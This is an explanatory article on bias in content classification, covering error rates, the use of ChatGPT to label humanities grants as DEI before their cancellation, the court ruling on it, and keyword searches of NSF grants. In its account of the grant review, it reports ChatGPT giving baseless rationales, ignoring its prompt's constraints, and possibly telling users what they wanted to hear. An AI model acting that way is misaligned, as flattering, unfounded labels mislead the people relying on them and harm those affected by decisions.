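# Bias in content classification by large language models: why text is flagged for mentioning race or gender

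## What a classifier does and when its labels are biased

Text classification means sorting texts into categories fixed in advance. Newspapers sort classified ads this way, email programs separate spam from other mail, and social media companies separate posts that break their rules from posts that do not. In recent years, many people have used large language models for this work, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A person describes the category in ordinary words, pastes in a text and gets back a label.

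The labels may be biased, following the mention of a race, gender or religion when they should follow what the text says or does. The labels can have serious consequences. In spring 2025, US officials used ChatGPT to pick out humanities grants as "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) before cancelling them. McMahon (2026), the presiding judge, examined that review in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. DEI refers to policies and values meant to include groups that have been excluded, though people dispute its limits.

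### A text, a category and a decision

In *Machine Learning in Automated Text Categorization*, Sebastiani defines the task as a true-or-false decision on each pair of a document and a category. A classifier is a procedure built to match the right answers as often as possible, though nobody can observe the right answer for every pair. Sometimes there is no single right answer. A news article about Bill Clinton at the funeral of the jazz trumpeter Dizzy Gillespie could go under Politics, Jazz, both or neither, and Sebastiani notes that expert indexers disagree over such cases fairly often.

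In practice, researchers score a classifier against reference labels that careful human judges give to a sample of the texts. The judges usually work from a codebook, a set of written rules that defines the category and lists inclusions, exclusions and borderline examples. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) warns that the sample must not include any examples used in the prompt, or the score will be too high. It also cautions that where the judges reach only moderate agreement, researchers should not expect near-perfect agreement from a model.

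### Word list, trained classifier, prompted model

The simplest tool is a word list, which a program uses to flag every text that contains a listed term. Its advantage is that anyone can see why it flagged a given text. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), which describes a system for sorting a central bank's notes on firms, identifies two weaknesses. The list is never complete, so it misses texts it should flag, and it ignores meaning, so it flags unrelated texts that happen to contain a listed term.

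A trained classifier learns from texts that people have labelled, using an algorithm that finds which features of the wording go with which label. In logistic regression, a common design, each feature has a weight. The program adds up the weights, converts the sum into a probability, and applies a cut-off to get a yes or no. Such models can be tiny. According to *LLMs or Naive Bayes?* (2026), one classical method trains in under a second on an ordinary processor, and a language model adds needless complexity and cost for projects that already have labelled data.

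Many projects have no labelled data. *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026) explains that a language model can work from a category's name or description, with few or no examples. This is called prompted classification, and Fang and colleagues describe its mechanism as logistic regression on a vast scale. The model breaks its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes thousands of internal features from these tokens, then uses the features to compute a probability for every token that could come next. If the prompt requires "Yes" or "No", the label is whichever answer is the more likely continuation. Many current models write out some reasoning first, and the answer then continues that reasoning too. The more likely answer may still be wrong, and a user cannot find an explanation for it by inspecting the model's internal weights, as they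 could with a word list.

Prompted classification also removes an unplanned safeguard. Human coders who are asked to label protests want to know whether a strike counts and how many people make a protest. *What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) points out that such questions used to force researchers to define their terms, whereas a language model can "fail silently" by returning plausible labels for a category that nobody has defined.

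### Naming a group, studying it, promoting a policy, breaking a rule

Suppose a historian applies for a grant with this description: "The project will use hospital records and interviews to write a history of Black nurses in Chicago from 1920 to 1960." Four questions about this description are easy to confuse.

A text that contains "Black" names a group, because "Black" is an identity term, a word that names a group by race, ethnicity, gender, religion, sexuality or disability. A list of identity terms can be used only to check whether a text names a group.

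Whether a text names a group is a separate question from whether it is about that group. A history of "the graduates of a segregated nursing school" could be about Black women without using a single identity term. An archive's description of its collections might name a Black nurses' association as one of forty donors of papers without being about Black nurses.

The historian's project does not promote a policy. It would if the historian also planned to persuade hospitals to set hiring targets for Black nurses or to drop such targets.

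Whether the project breaks a rule depends on the rule, which the project's description does not contain. A fund that pays only for work on the years before 1900 would have to refuse the project, but a ban on spending grant money on political advocacy would not apply to it.

A text mentions a group if it names or studies the group, and promotion means advancing a policy or a view about the group. The acting chairman of the humanities agency made the same distinction in testimony quoted by McMahon, when he saw no basis for concluding that one grant would "advance a particular social or political point of view".

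Philosophers draw an older, narrower distinction between using a word and mentioning it. A speaker uses the word "bananas" in "Bananas have a peel" and mentions it in "'Bananas' has seven letters." *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) applied this distinction to replies that quote a hateful claim in order to rebut it. GPT-4, then a leading model, mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate speech. That finding is now dated, and it covers only part of the problem with grants. The historian of Black nurses quotes nobody and uses "Black" in its ordinary sense, so a model could handle quotation flawlessly and still mistake the study of a group for advocacy on its behalf.

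### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

Let the category be "promotes a DEI policy", and let careful judges supply the reference labels. A yes/no label then has four possible outcomes.

| | Judges: promotes a DEI policy | Judges: does not |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags the text | True positive (TP): the campaign for hiring targets, flagged | False positive (FP): the history of Black nurses, flagged |
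| Classifier does not flag it | False negative (FN): the campaign, missed | True negative (TN): the history, left alone |

Google, in its course material on machine learning, builds the usual rates from these counts:

- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of texts outside the category that the classifier flags anyway.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged texts that belong in the category.
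- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of texts in the category that the classifier flags.

False positives worsen both the false positive rate and precision, but the two measures have different denominators. A grant holder with a harmless project needs the false positive rate, which is the risk of being flagged by mistake, while an official reviewing flagged grants needs the precision, which is the share flagged correctly. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a re-test of hate speech detectors on machine-written text, Google's toxicity classifier Perspective correctly flagged 87 texts about gay people as hateful and wrongly flagged 508, including one that began "Gay people are awesome". Its precision on these texts was 87 / (87 + 508), or about 15%. Calculating the false positive rate would also require the number of harmless texts that Perspective did not flag.

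No single rate is enough to judge a classifier, since one that flags almost nothing will rarely flag harmless text, and one that flags almost everything will rarely miss hateful text. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) tests hate speech detectors on short sentences, including harmless ones such as "I love immigrants" and hateful ones such as "I hate immigrants". SiftNinja, a commercial filter, wrongly flagged none of the 126 neutral sentences that merely named a group, but it also caught none of 140 sentences that described groups in very negative terms. One of the trained research models had the opposite problem, flagging almost four-fifths of the neutral sentences.

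Accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, is most misleading when the category is rare. If one text in a hundred belongs to the category, a program that never flags anything is 99% accurate. Lowering the cut-off for a flag usually raises recall and lowers precision, so the choice between tools depends on whether missing a text or wrongly flagging one is worse. In the central bank's case, the word list had the higher F1 score, a kind of average of precision and recall, while the classifier based on a language model had the higher precision.

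### Random error, a category drawn too widely, and bias

An error rate counts wrong labels but doesn't separate random errors from systematic ones. Random errors occur when a description is ambiguous or the model draws its answer partly by chance, and they lean in no particular direction. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) compares this to measuring someone's height with a ruler, where each reading is slightly off but the average of many readings approaches the true height. For the same reason, Fang and colleagues suggest running a prompt several times and taking the majority answer, though this doesn't correct an error that comes out the same way every time.

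Such steady error can arise when a model consistently applies too broad a category. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, ran four current Chinese-made models on the HateCheck sentences and found 26 that all four got wrong. Of these, 24 abused an individual or another target that is not a protected group, as in "You are human garbage." HateCheck reserves "hate speech" for abuse aimed at people for belonging to a protected group, but the models used a broader definition. Which definition is right depends on the purpose. Halterman and Keith compare four established codebooks for "protest" and show that the sentence "a group of angry youth smashed the windows of businesses" counts as a protest under some and not under others. They separate errors in the definition from errors in applying it, and their simulations show that a more accurate model does not repair a faulty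 definition.

Bias is error that falls more heavily on texts that mention certain groups, and it can mean too few flags as well as too many. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of dating sites, where both men and women overstate their height, but men do it more often and by more. Because these errors follow gender, averaging does not remove them. A classifier can be biased in the same way and still score very well overall. Wang and Song tested four models on 421 sentence templates, changing only the group named. All four scored above 0.95 on balanced accuracy, which gives hateful and harmless sentences equal weight. Yet one model missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and another missed them 4.4 points more often. "I really can't stand women like you" passed as personal dislike, while the same sentence about trans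 people counted as hate.

A raw gap between groups does not prove bias, though. One model in that study wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Most of those false positives contained slurs that members of a group have reclaimed, which the test set includes for only some groups. When the sentences were identical across groups, the gap shrank to 3.6 points.

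A label can be both too wide and biased. If a classifier applies "promotes a DEI policy" to any text that mentions a group, it may flag both a history of Black nurses and a history of Polish miners, and swapping one group for the other will not reveal the bias. The false positives still occur in texts that name groups and not in a history of bridge-building. Detecting this bias requires comparing texts that contain identity terms with texts that don't. *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (2020) does this by comparing the false positive rates of the two.

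The pattern of a labeller's errors can matter more than their number. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) simulated a drug trial in which an automatic labeller read patients' records for side effects. The drug's true effect was 1.0. A labeller that was right 85% of the time, with random mistakes, reduced the estimated effect to about 0.62. Another was right 93.6% of the time, but its mistakes were mostly missed side effects in patients who had taken the drug, and it reduced the estimate to 0.37.

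### Whose bias it is

"Biased" can describe the model, the prompt or the criterion of the person who set the task, and the remedy differs in each case.

A model's bias persists across tasks. The first version of Perspective linked words like "gay" and "transgender" with toxicity for all its users, and a later version reduced the fault without removing it, as *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) reports. A good definition in the prompt may not help, because a model can use its general idea of a concept instead of the definition it was given. *Codebook LLMs* (2024) raises this risk for political science.

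If the fault is in the prompt, rewording the prompt changes it, even when the model stays the same. For a text on the history of Black nurses, a model is much more likely to answer yes to "Does this relate at all to DEI?" than to "Does this promote a DEI policy?" Even changes that should be neutral can affect the labels. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He and Brandt (2026) reversed the order of the entries in a codebook without changing any definitions, and 21.2% of the labels changed on a set of 312 examples. This instability becomes bias only if the changes fall unevenly across groups.

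The criterion is what the person wants to find. Suppose an official counts any study of Black history as DEI. A model that flags the nurses then meets the official's criterion, and if the judges who give the reference labels share the official's view, the false positive rate will be zero. Error rates cannot reveal a bias that the reference labels contain. Jacobs and Wallach describe a similar problem in US health care, where programs meant for the patients with the greatest needs selected patients by predicted cost. Black patients had had less access to care and so had cost less, which means even a perfect forecast of costs would have understated their needs. In one such system, they made up only 18% of those selected.

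PBS reported that the judge in the grant case rejected the government's argument that ChatGPT, not the government, was responsible for any sorting by viewpoint. Running the same prompt on a second model, or a different prompt on the same model, can show where a label came from, but not whether the criterion was fair. Jacobs and Wallach say that disputes over rival definitions of fairness are about values, and that people should argue them openly as such, where those affected can follow, rather than within the mathematics.

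## How ChatGPT was used to label humanities grants as DEI

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that funds work in history, literature, philosophy and related fields. In the first three days of April 2025, more than 1,400 of its grant holders lost their funding, over $100 million in all. Scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and seven grant holders sued. The fullest account of how officials chose the grants is Judge McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* of May 7, 2026.

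ChatGPT's role in the decision came out late. The letter to grant holders that McMahon reproduces mentioned the President's agenda but not DEI or AI. When the government had to hand over the documents behind the decision, it first produced 27, none of which dealt with keyword searches or ChatGPT. McMahon ordered a wider search, and the government then produced about 3,700 more.

### Staff ratings and a word list

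In January 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to end their DEI programs and grants and to stop funding "gender ideology". NEH staff rated every grant from the Biden years high, medium, low or not applicable. The government later agreed in court that staff had rated the grants on how far they promoted DEI, which is a narrower test than the one ChatGPT was later given.

On March 12, the agency's chair left at Trump's direction, TribLive reported. Two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House body tasked with cutting federal spending, arrived the same day. The two, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, were in their twenties and had no experience in the humanities or in awarding grants. At the agency, they dealt mainly with Michael McDonald, its general counsel, who had become acting chairman.

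Fox began sorting NEH grants before the first meeting. He searched their short descriptions for a list of words, which he kept on a spreadsheet tab titled "Detection Codes". Some of the words named groups, such as "Tribal", "Immigrants", "Indigenous" and "Gay". Others named values or ideas, such as "Equality", "Solidarity", "Citizenship" and "Melting Pot". He sorted the grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants", and admitted under oath that these headings were subjective. One of the "craziest" grants would have let people explore two ancient sites in the American Southwest in virtual reality, with guidance from Native American communities. Another was for a book on activism over HIV and AIDS in US prisons.

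According to 404 Media's *I Watched 6 Hours of DOGE Bro Testimony*, Fox's search terms included "Black" and "homosexual" but not "white" or "caucasian". A search for them could find a history of Black soldiers but would miss a history of white soldiers. 404 Media says Fox ran this scan with ChatGPT, whereas McMahon treats the word search and the ChatGPT review as separate steps. Her account fits the exhibits better, since the prompt Fox gave ChatGPT contains no list of words.

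### The prompt and the spreadsheet

Fox used ChatGPT to find more grants to cancel, testifying that he wanted to put additional ones "[o]n the road to termination". McMahon describes his targets as the grants that staff had rated "not applicable". Fox did not need ChatGPT for the grants that staff had already flagged. He marked all of those as DEI, whatever level staff had rated them, according to the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS, 2026), a federation of scholarly organizations and one of the plaintiffs, which has published the exhibits with a short description of each.

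The prompt had four sentences. Fox first asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He then told ChatGPT to respond "factually in less than 120 characters" and to begin with "Yes." or "No.", followed by "a brief explanation". In the last sentence, which ACLS and Fortune (2026) both quote but McMahon does not, he told it not to use the phrases "this initiative" or "this description".

Fox gave no definition of DEI, and the government conceded that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. A project needed only to relate "at all" to this undefined category, wording that makes a yes more likely. The only information Fox entered about each project was the short description in the agency's spreadsheet. Asked whether he and Fox had looked at applications or other outside sources, Cavanaugh answered, "We did not." He considered the descriptions thorough.

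Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations word for word into spreadsheets with columns headed "Yes / No DEI?" and "DEI Rationale". McDonald received the spreadsheets without knowing that ChatGPT had written the rationales, and later testified that AI was not an appropriate tool for the job. In an April 1 email, he asked Fox to spare every grant whose own rationale made clear that it had no DEI component, but conceded, "it's your decision". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected the recommendation. Fox sent the termination notices from an address outside the agency, with McDonald's name typed at the bottom.

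### What the counts measure

Several numbers appear in the case, and they do not all describe the same set of grants.

| Count | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 1,295 | Biden-era grants on the list that Cavanaugh sent to McDonald on March 12, with about $322 million still unpaid |
| 1,162 | Grant descriptions that Fox submitted to ChatGPT |
| 1,057 | Cancelled grants that DOGE had identified as DEI |
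| About 1,477 | Grants on DOGE's lists to cancel |
| About 40 | Biden-era grants that DOGE spared |

DOGE listed 1,477 grants for cancellation, about 97% of the roughly 1,517 that were either cancelled or spared. McMahon cites the list of terminated grants for both this figure and the 1,057 grants labelled as DEI, so the 1,057 are among the 1,477. About seven in ten of the cancelled grants therefore carried a DEI label, and roughly 420 did not.

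Dividing 1,057 by 1,162 does not give the share of descriptions to which ChatGPT answered "Yes", because the two numbers come from different lists. The 1,057 may include grants that staff had flagged and that Fox marked as DEI himself. TribLive gives the same number for the first spreadsheet that the DOGE team made, and reports that within two weeks Fox and Cavanaugh had found hundreds more grants that they considered DEI-related or simply "wasteful".

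These counts can't be used to calculate a false positive rate, because nobody gave the descriptions careful reference labels. The closest substitute is the ratings by the agency's staff. If staff had rated the grants behind all 1,162 descriptions "not applicable", every "Yes" from ChatGPT contradicted their judgment. McMahon's account of Fox's purpose suggests they had, but she also writes that he submitted "each" description from the agency's spreadsheet, so some of the grants may have had other ratings.

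### Labels that followed a group

In many of the answers McMahon quotes, ChatGPT gave the group a project was about as its reason. One grant would have paid for a documentary on the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black people during Reconstruction, after the US Civil War. ChatGPT labelled the project DEI because it dealt with an event that "significantly impacted Black civil rights". It labelled a study of comics and other graphic narratives by Jewish women who survived Nazi persecution as DEI because the study revealed "diverse, gendered ways" of experiencing the Holocaust. It gave the same label to an English translation of Anne de Graville, a French Renaissance poet, because of her influence on women's movements.

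Sometimes the group was only part of the subject. ChatGPT labeled a Kansas City workshop on the Jazz Age and the Great Depression as DEI for covering "diverse histories, including Black and Latinx communities". It also labeled a project that would have used special imaging to read damaged manuscripts of ancient writings attributed to Moses, giving a one-sentence rationale that linked the work to "Jewish thought".

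For some grants, McMahon doesn't quote ChatGPT's rationale and instead infers it from the grant's description. One was a history of American women in Paris from the 1890s to 1968. She says ChatGPT labelled it DEI "apparently" because it concerned women's interests and achievements. Another was *A Lethal Education*, a study of deaths at the boarding schools where the US government sent Native American children between 1819 and 1934. Both inferences are plausible, but they are weaker evidence than a rationale from ChatGPT that names the group.

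Two grants for veterans come close to a controlled comparison. The first would have paid for discussions of Chinese American veterans' experiences from the Second World War to Afghanistan. ChatGPT answered "Yes", because the project aimed to "uplift and recognize" their contributions. In the second, veterans and serving soldiers would have read war literature, and so would the wider West Texas community, in separate forums. ChatGPT answered "No", because the project "focuses on veterans". McMahon concludes that the veterans' ethnicity explains the different answers. She may be right, but the descriptions also differed in other ways. The Chinese American project set out to recognize its subjects' service, and a model might associate that aim with DEI regardless of the group. Testing her conclusion properly would require two descriptions that differ only in the words "Chinese American".

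Whether these labels count as errors depends on the criterion. McMahon grants that several of the projects had "some logical relationship" to themes that the administration disliked. McDonald, who had a narrower idea of DEI, testified that the Colfax documentary was not DEI. Fox thought it was. When a lawyer asked how he decided what concerned a minority, he replied, "Inherently focused on any ethnicity, culture, gender". ChatGPT's label for the documentary was correct by that standard, so any fault is in the standard.

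DOGE did not apply the standard evenly. The list of grants to keep included work on Victorian poets, a German philosopher and an Italian composer, although their ethnicity and culture could have counted too. McMahon found no grants about Indigenous Americans on the list. This contrast is weak evidence about ChatGPT, though, because according to ACLS, McDonald and his colleague Adam Wolfson compiled the list as a recommendation.

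### Labels with no group to follow

Other labels had nothing to do with a disadvantaged group. ChatGPT labeled a project to publish all the surviving inscribed laws of classical Rome as DEI on the grounds that it "contributes to understanding Roman history and law". The Boston Symphony Orchestra wanted to digitize decaying tapes of Boston Pops radio concerts from 1958 to 1979, and ChatGPT's response was that preserving them promoted DEI "by sharing valuable cultural heritage". Its rationale for a history of how the plastics industry won over city governments between 1950 and 1980 summarized the project's subject and ended with "#DEI".

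ChatGPT may have labeled a whaling museum's grant as DEI because of the single word "inclusive". The museum had asked for money to design an "inclusive" and "inquiry-based" exhibit around a whale skeleton, and ChatGPT replied that an inclusive experience was "aligned with DEI principles". The museum was using the word to describe an exhibit for all its visitors. ChatGPT used similar language in its rationales for a museum of metalwork, which it said promoted "inclusivity in the field", and for a plan to digitize old medical books with paper flaps that readers can lift. McDonald said that the rationale for the flap books "mischaracterizes the grant".

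ChatGPT labelled a restoration project in Albany, New York, as DEI for "preserving and celebrating" the architecture and culture of the Dutch colonial period. This project is harder to classify because it concerns a particular people, but McMahon points out that the Dutch settlers of Albany were not a historically marginalized group. If a project about any culture counts as DEI, the category includes most of the humanities.

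A model that reacted only to the names of minorities would not have labeled the grants on Roman law and plastics as DEI. ChatGPT was also applying a DEI category with almost no limits, and removing every reference to race, gender or religion from the descriptions would not have corrected that. The labels could still have been biased too.

McMahon's examples show that both failures happened, but not how often each occurred or which was more common. She writes of "hundreds of instances" in which the rationale rested solely on a protected trait such as race or gender, and of "countless" labels with no discernible link to DEI. She was illustrating legal conclusions, and did not draw a random sample or score the labels against a codebook.

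### Who answers for the labels

The government blamed ChatGPT for any sorting by viewpoint, arguing that Fox had used it only to bring out the relevant context in the grant descriptions and to inform the rationales. Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step".

That description would be accurate only if someone examined the answers before acting on them. McMahon found no evidence that Fox or Cavanaugh had meaningfully reviewed whether a rationale made sense. The government also could not name one grant for which Fox read the rationale, disagreed with it and left the grant in place.

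Fox's own testimony also undercut the argument. He agreed with ChatGPT's classification of the Colfax documentary as DEI, explaining, "It's focused on a singular race." He also called *My Underground Mother*, a documentary about Jewish women whom the Nazis forced into slave labor, "inherently related to DEI" because it was about "marginalized female voices during the Holocaust". He testified in January 2026, ten months after the review, so his answers don't prove that he considered either label at the time, but they show that he could see the reason for the labels and found nothing wrong with it. Asked whether he had done anything to keep ChatGPT's interpretation of DEI from discriminating by race, he said no.

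McMahon held that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE picked the tool, wrote the question, set the criterion and adopted the answers, so in constitutional terms the classifications were the government's own. She compared the defense to that of a lawyer who files a brief citing cases an AI invented and then blames the software. Her reasoning would apply equally if DOGE had used a word list or a hired contractor.

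### Why ChatGPT answered "Yes"

McMahon offers one possible explanation for the stranger rationales. She writes that it would "hardly be surprising" if ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that Fox and Cavanaugh were looking for reasons to call grants DEI, and had supplied reasons to satisfy them. She bases this conjecture on the tendency of such tools to make things up and the poor quality of the rationales, and cites no experiment or expert witness.

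Her explanation works best if Fox entered the descriptions one after another in a single conversation, where each new answer could draw on his earlier requests. The opinion does not specify whether he did. If he started a new conversation each time, ChatGPT could infer what he wanted only from that one prompt. It also answered "No" at least sometimes, as with the West Texas veterans, so it was not agreeing to everything. A more mundane explanation, which also predicts many "Yes" answers, is that Fox asked about any relation "at all" to a term he had not defined, and a model can connect almost any cultural project with inclusion if a faint connection is enough.

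The published prompt may not fully explain the answers. Fox told ChatGPT to avoid the phrases "this initiative" and "this description" and to stay under 120 characters. But the "No" for the West Texas veterans contains "This initiative", and the answer about plastics contains "This description" and runs to almost 180 characters. Either ChatGPT did not follow its instructions or Fox added the prompt's last sentence after some of the answers had come back. McMahon does not identify the version of ChatGPT.

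To separate the possible causes, a researcher would have to run the same descriptions several times in fresh conversations, with and without a definition of DEI, and on more than one model. Even then, a test on today's ChatGPT would not reproduce the March 2025 version. Fox's private messages don't help either. In the *Video-Recorded Deposition of Justin Fox* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2026), he said that his Signal messages to colleagues had deleted automatically and that the substantive work took place elsewhere.

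It is also uncertain how many grants were cancelled because of ChatGPT's answers. A "Yes" was enough to cancel a grant, since Cavanaugh agreed that nothing related to DEI could go on the list to keep. But a "No" offered little protection. On April 1, McDonald emailed a plea for grants whose rationales showed no DEI component, and about 420 grants lost their funding without a DEI label. He testified that the aim was a "clean slate" after the Biden years. Only about 40 grants were spared, so many of those that ChatGPT labelled DEI might have been cancelled under any prompt. McMahon found that the 1,057 grants were cancelled solely on the ground of DEI, and the government admitted that it had ended them as DEI. This does not establish what the government would have done if ChatGPT had answered differently.

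### The ruling

McMahon ruled against the government on three grounds, the first of which was freedom of speech. NEH grants fund private scholars and institutions, who speak for themselves, and the government may not withdraw that support because it dislikes the views in their work. She treated DEI as a viewpoint, namely that excluding historically disadvantaged groups is undesirable. Whether a grant actually expressed that view did not matter, because DOGE had acted on its belief that the grant did. The same argument succeeded for the grants for the Roman laws and the Holocaust documentary, so the ruling does not measure ChatGPT's accuracy.

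The government replied that it need not subsidize every kind of speech. McMahon agreed, and accepted that a new administration may set lawful priorities for future grants. But these grants had already been awarded, and Congress had never excluded DEI from the agency's work. Congress had in fact directed NEH to support projects that reflect the country's "diversity and richness", including the culture of minority and tribal communities. ChatGPT had labeled a plan to digitize African American newspapers as DEI for sharing "underrepresented voices", which is close to what Congress directed the agency to fund.

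McMahon's second ground was equal protection, the constitutional rule against unjustified distinctions by race, sex and similar traits. She found such distinctions in both Fox's Detection Codes and ChatGPT's rationales. The labels sorted projects by the people they were about, not grant holders by their own race, but she still treated this as classification by race. The government denied that it had used protected traits and asked for the most lenient legal test, which requires only that an action rationally serve a legitimate purpose. It said its purposes were to promote merit, end preferential treatment and reduce waste. McMahon held that classifications by race, ethnicity, national origin or religion must meet the strictest test. She also held that these would fail even the lenient one, because DOGE had never compared the merit of any grants, and a project on Chinese American veterans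 is no more wasteful than one on veterans in West Texas.

The third ground was that DOGE had no legal authority to cancel the grants, because Congress gave the power over NEH grants to the agency's chair. The cancellations would have been unlawful on this ground even if every label had been correct.

McMahon declared the cancellations void, ordered the government to withdraw the notices, and barred it from ending the same grants again for the same reasons, but she did not order it to pay. The Tucker Act reserves most contract claims for money from the federal government to a special court, and in 2025 the Supreme Court relied on it in emergency orders about other cancelled grants. In one case, about research grants from the National Institutes of Health, the justices by a single deciding vote let the cancellations stand for the time being but left in place a lower court's order against the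 guidance behind them. McMahon said her case differed because the claims she decided rested on the Constitution and on DOGE's lack of authority, not on a contract or the general statute for challenging agency decisions. She acknowledged that grant holders who want to enforce payment may have to sue separately in the special court.

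## Why word lists and trained models react to identity terms

Before Fox searched for his "Detection Codes", staff for Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, ran a larger search. In 2024, they searched the descriptions of more than 32,000 grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds research across science and engineering. According to *Cruz-Led Investigation Uncovers $2 Billion in Woke DEI Grants at NSF*, a Senate Commerce Committee statement that accompanied the full database in February 2025, over 3,400 grants worth more than $2.05 billion had gone to projects that promoted DEI or "neo-Marxist class warfare propaganda".

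A word list, a trained classifier and a language model can each flag a text because it mentions a group. They do so for different reasons, so a fix for one may not work on another.

### A search for 699 terms

House Science Committee Democrats (2025), who reject Cruz's findings, sent NSF's director a staff report that reprints his method and terms. The list has 699 words and phrases under five headings: status, social justice, gender, race and environmental justice. Some name groups or causes, such as "Black women" and "antiracist", while others are everyday words, such as "status", "historically", "political" and "barrier". "Female" and "women" count on their own, but "male" and "men" count only inside phrases such as "white men", so a study of female frogs contains a listed term while a study of male frogs may not.

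Cruz's staff narrowed the grants down in steps:

| Step | Grants left |
|---|---|
| All NSF grants awarded from January 20, 2021 to April 4, 2024 | 32,198 |
| Keep those with at least one listed term | 29,099 |
| Remove those with only one | 25,981 |
| Apply an Excel formula meant to confirm that the terms described DEI | 12,295 |
| Again remove those with only one term | 6,580 |
| Search for words with several meanings, such as "barrier" and "black", and remove grants that used them scientifically | 3,514 |
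| Read 1,461 grants individually | 3,483 |

About 90% of the descriptions contained a listed term, so the list alone excluded few grants. Later filters did most of the sorting, and outsiders cannot fully check them because the staff did not disclose the Excel formula. Hicks (2025), in *Weaponized metascience*, points out that the filter for grants with only one match removed 5,715 grants on its second pass, when the first pass should have left none to remove. Hicks, a computational social scientist, suspects a reporting error or a fault in the scripts. But the removals may not be an error, because the Excel formula ran between the two passes and looked for whole phrases. A grant that contained "cultural" and "bias" in separate places could have lost both matches and been left with one other.

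In the last step, staff removed 31 of the 1,461 grants they read, or about 2%. At the same rate, they would also have removed about 44 of the 2,053 grants that nobody read. House Science Committee Democrats estimated more than 70, apparently by applying the rate to the whole list. The 2% measures only how often the staff changed their minds under their own idea of DEI.

ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, ran a different check in February 2025. It gave about 3,500 grant descriptions to one of the models behind ChatGPT and told it to act as an investigative journalist looking for Marxist propaganda, "woke ideology" or DEI. A model given such a prompt is likely to flag text, so the reporters were most interested in the grants it didn't flag. They then read the full summaries of those grants and many others.

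A $470,000 study of mint plants seems to have ended up on the list because it used "diversify" about the plants and "female" about a young scientist on the team. In a project on sensors for infectious diseases, "POC" meant "point of care", not "people of color", and the "barrier" was part of the sensor. A project on severe bleeding mentioned "trauma" and gunshot "victims". House Democrats also cite a computer vision project that called neural networks "biased" toward textures in images. ProPublica gave no count of such errors, and it inferred the likely triggers by comparing the project summaries with the word list.

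Other grants did mention social groups, but only in passing. By law, NSF must consider how each project will benefit society, and one of several accepted benefits is "expanding participation of women and individuals from underrepresented groups". A $6 million nuclear astrophysics project therefore included a summer school meant to interest students in the field, especially women and minorities. House Democrats, who oppose the list, say that most of the flagged grants were on it because of such passages, and they give examples to support this.

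Sometimes the researcher had not written the flagged words. Dominic Boyer, an anthropologist studying ways to reduce flooding in Houston, first assumed his grant was flagged because he worked with mostly Black, Hispanic and Asian neighborhoods. ProPublica traced the likely triggers, "socioeconomic" and "equal opportunity", to NSF's standard description of the program that funded him. The agency wrote that description during Trump's first term, and the same passage appears in more than two dozen other grants on the list.

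The search also flagged grants of the kind it was meant to find. Undark (2025) cites a $1.2 million grant to the Colorado School of Mines for a center that trains engineering students to promote equity among their peers.

### Errors a language model can avoid and errors it can keep

Language models handle words with several meanings much better than word lists do. A model computes its features for "POC" partly from the surrounding words, so the term has different features next to "biosensor" than next to "communities". ProPublica's check depended on this ability. But models can still get the meaning wrong. ChatGPT apparently made the same kind of mistake as the search that flagged the mint plants when it labelled the whaling museum's "inclusive" exhibit as DEI.

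Passing mentions are harder to classify, because the words have their usual meaning. The astrophysics project did plan to attract women and minorities, so whether a model flags it depends largely on the wording of the prompt. House Democrats suggest asking a language model for the primary and secondary goals of each grant, which would separate the research from the outreach.

Better processing of English does not help a model handle standard agency text, because the model would need information that NSF wrote the passage. A model given one description at a time cannot detect that the same paragraph appears in two dozen others, but a short program that searches for repeated text could. House Democrats found that 14% of the award descriptions were duplicates.

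A language model can also wrongly flag a text that contains no listed term, which a word list cannot do. ChatGPT's label for the laws of classical Rome may be an example.

### How a group's name comes to predict abuse

A trained classifier has no list of forbidden words, but a group's name can end up with a high weight without anyone intending it.

Suppose that people have labelled 1,000 comments and judged 100 of them abusive. A group's name appears in 12 of the abusive comments and in 8 of the 900 harmless ones. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a comment is abusive if all we know is that it contains the name:

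P(abusive | name) = P(name | abusive) × P(abusive) / P(name) = 0.12 × 0.10 / 0.02 = 0.60

The name has raised the chance of abuse from 10% to 60%. Odds make it easier to see how evidence from the name combines with evidence from the rest of the sentence. Before we read a comment, the odds that it is abusive are 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. The name is 13.5 times as common in abusive comments (12%) as in harmless ones (0.89%), so it multiplies the odds by 13.5. They become 13.5 to 9, which is again a 60% chance.

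A simple classifier treats each word as separate evidence, even in a harmless sentence such as "I am a ___ teacher", with the group's name in the gap. If the other words are equally common in abusive and harmless comments, they don't change the odds of abuse implied by the name, and a classifier with a 50% cut-off flags the sentence. If "teacher" is three times as common in harmless comments, the chance of abuse drops to 33% and the sentence passes. Short sentences are the most likely to be wrongly flagged because they contain few other words to outweigh the name.

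In this collection, 12 of the 20 comments that contain the group's name are abusive, so the classifier has learned a real pattern. It goes wrong when it applies that pattern to a harmless sentence. These errors would do the most damage on a forum where members of the group talk to each other, because harmless comments there use the name all the time. More complex classifiers can learn that context matters, but only if the training data contain enough harmless uses of the name.

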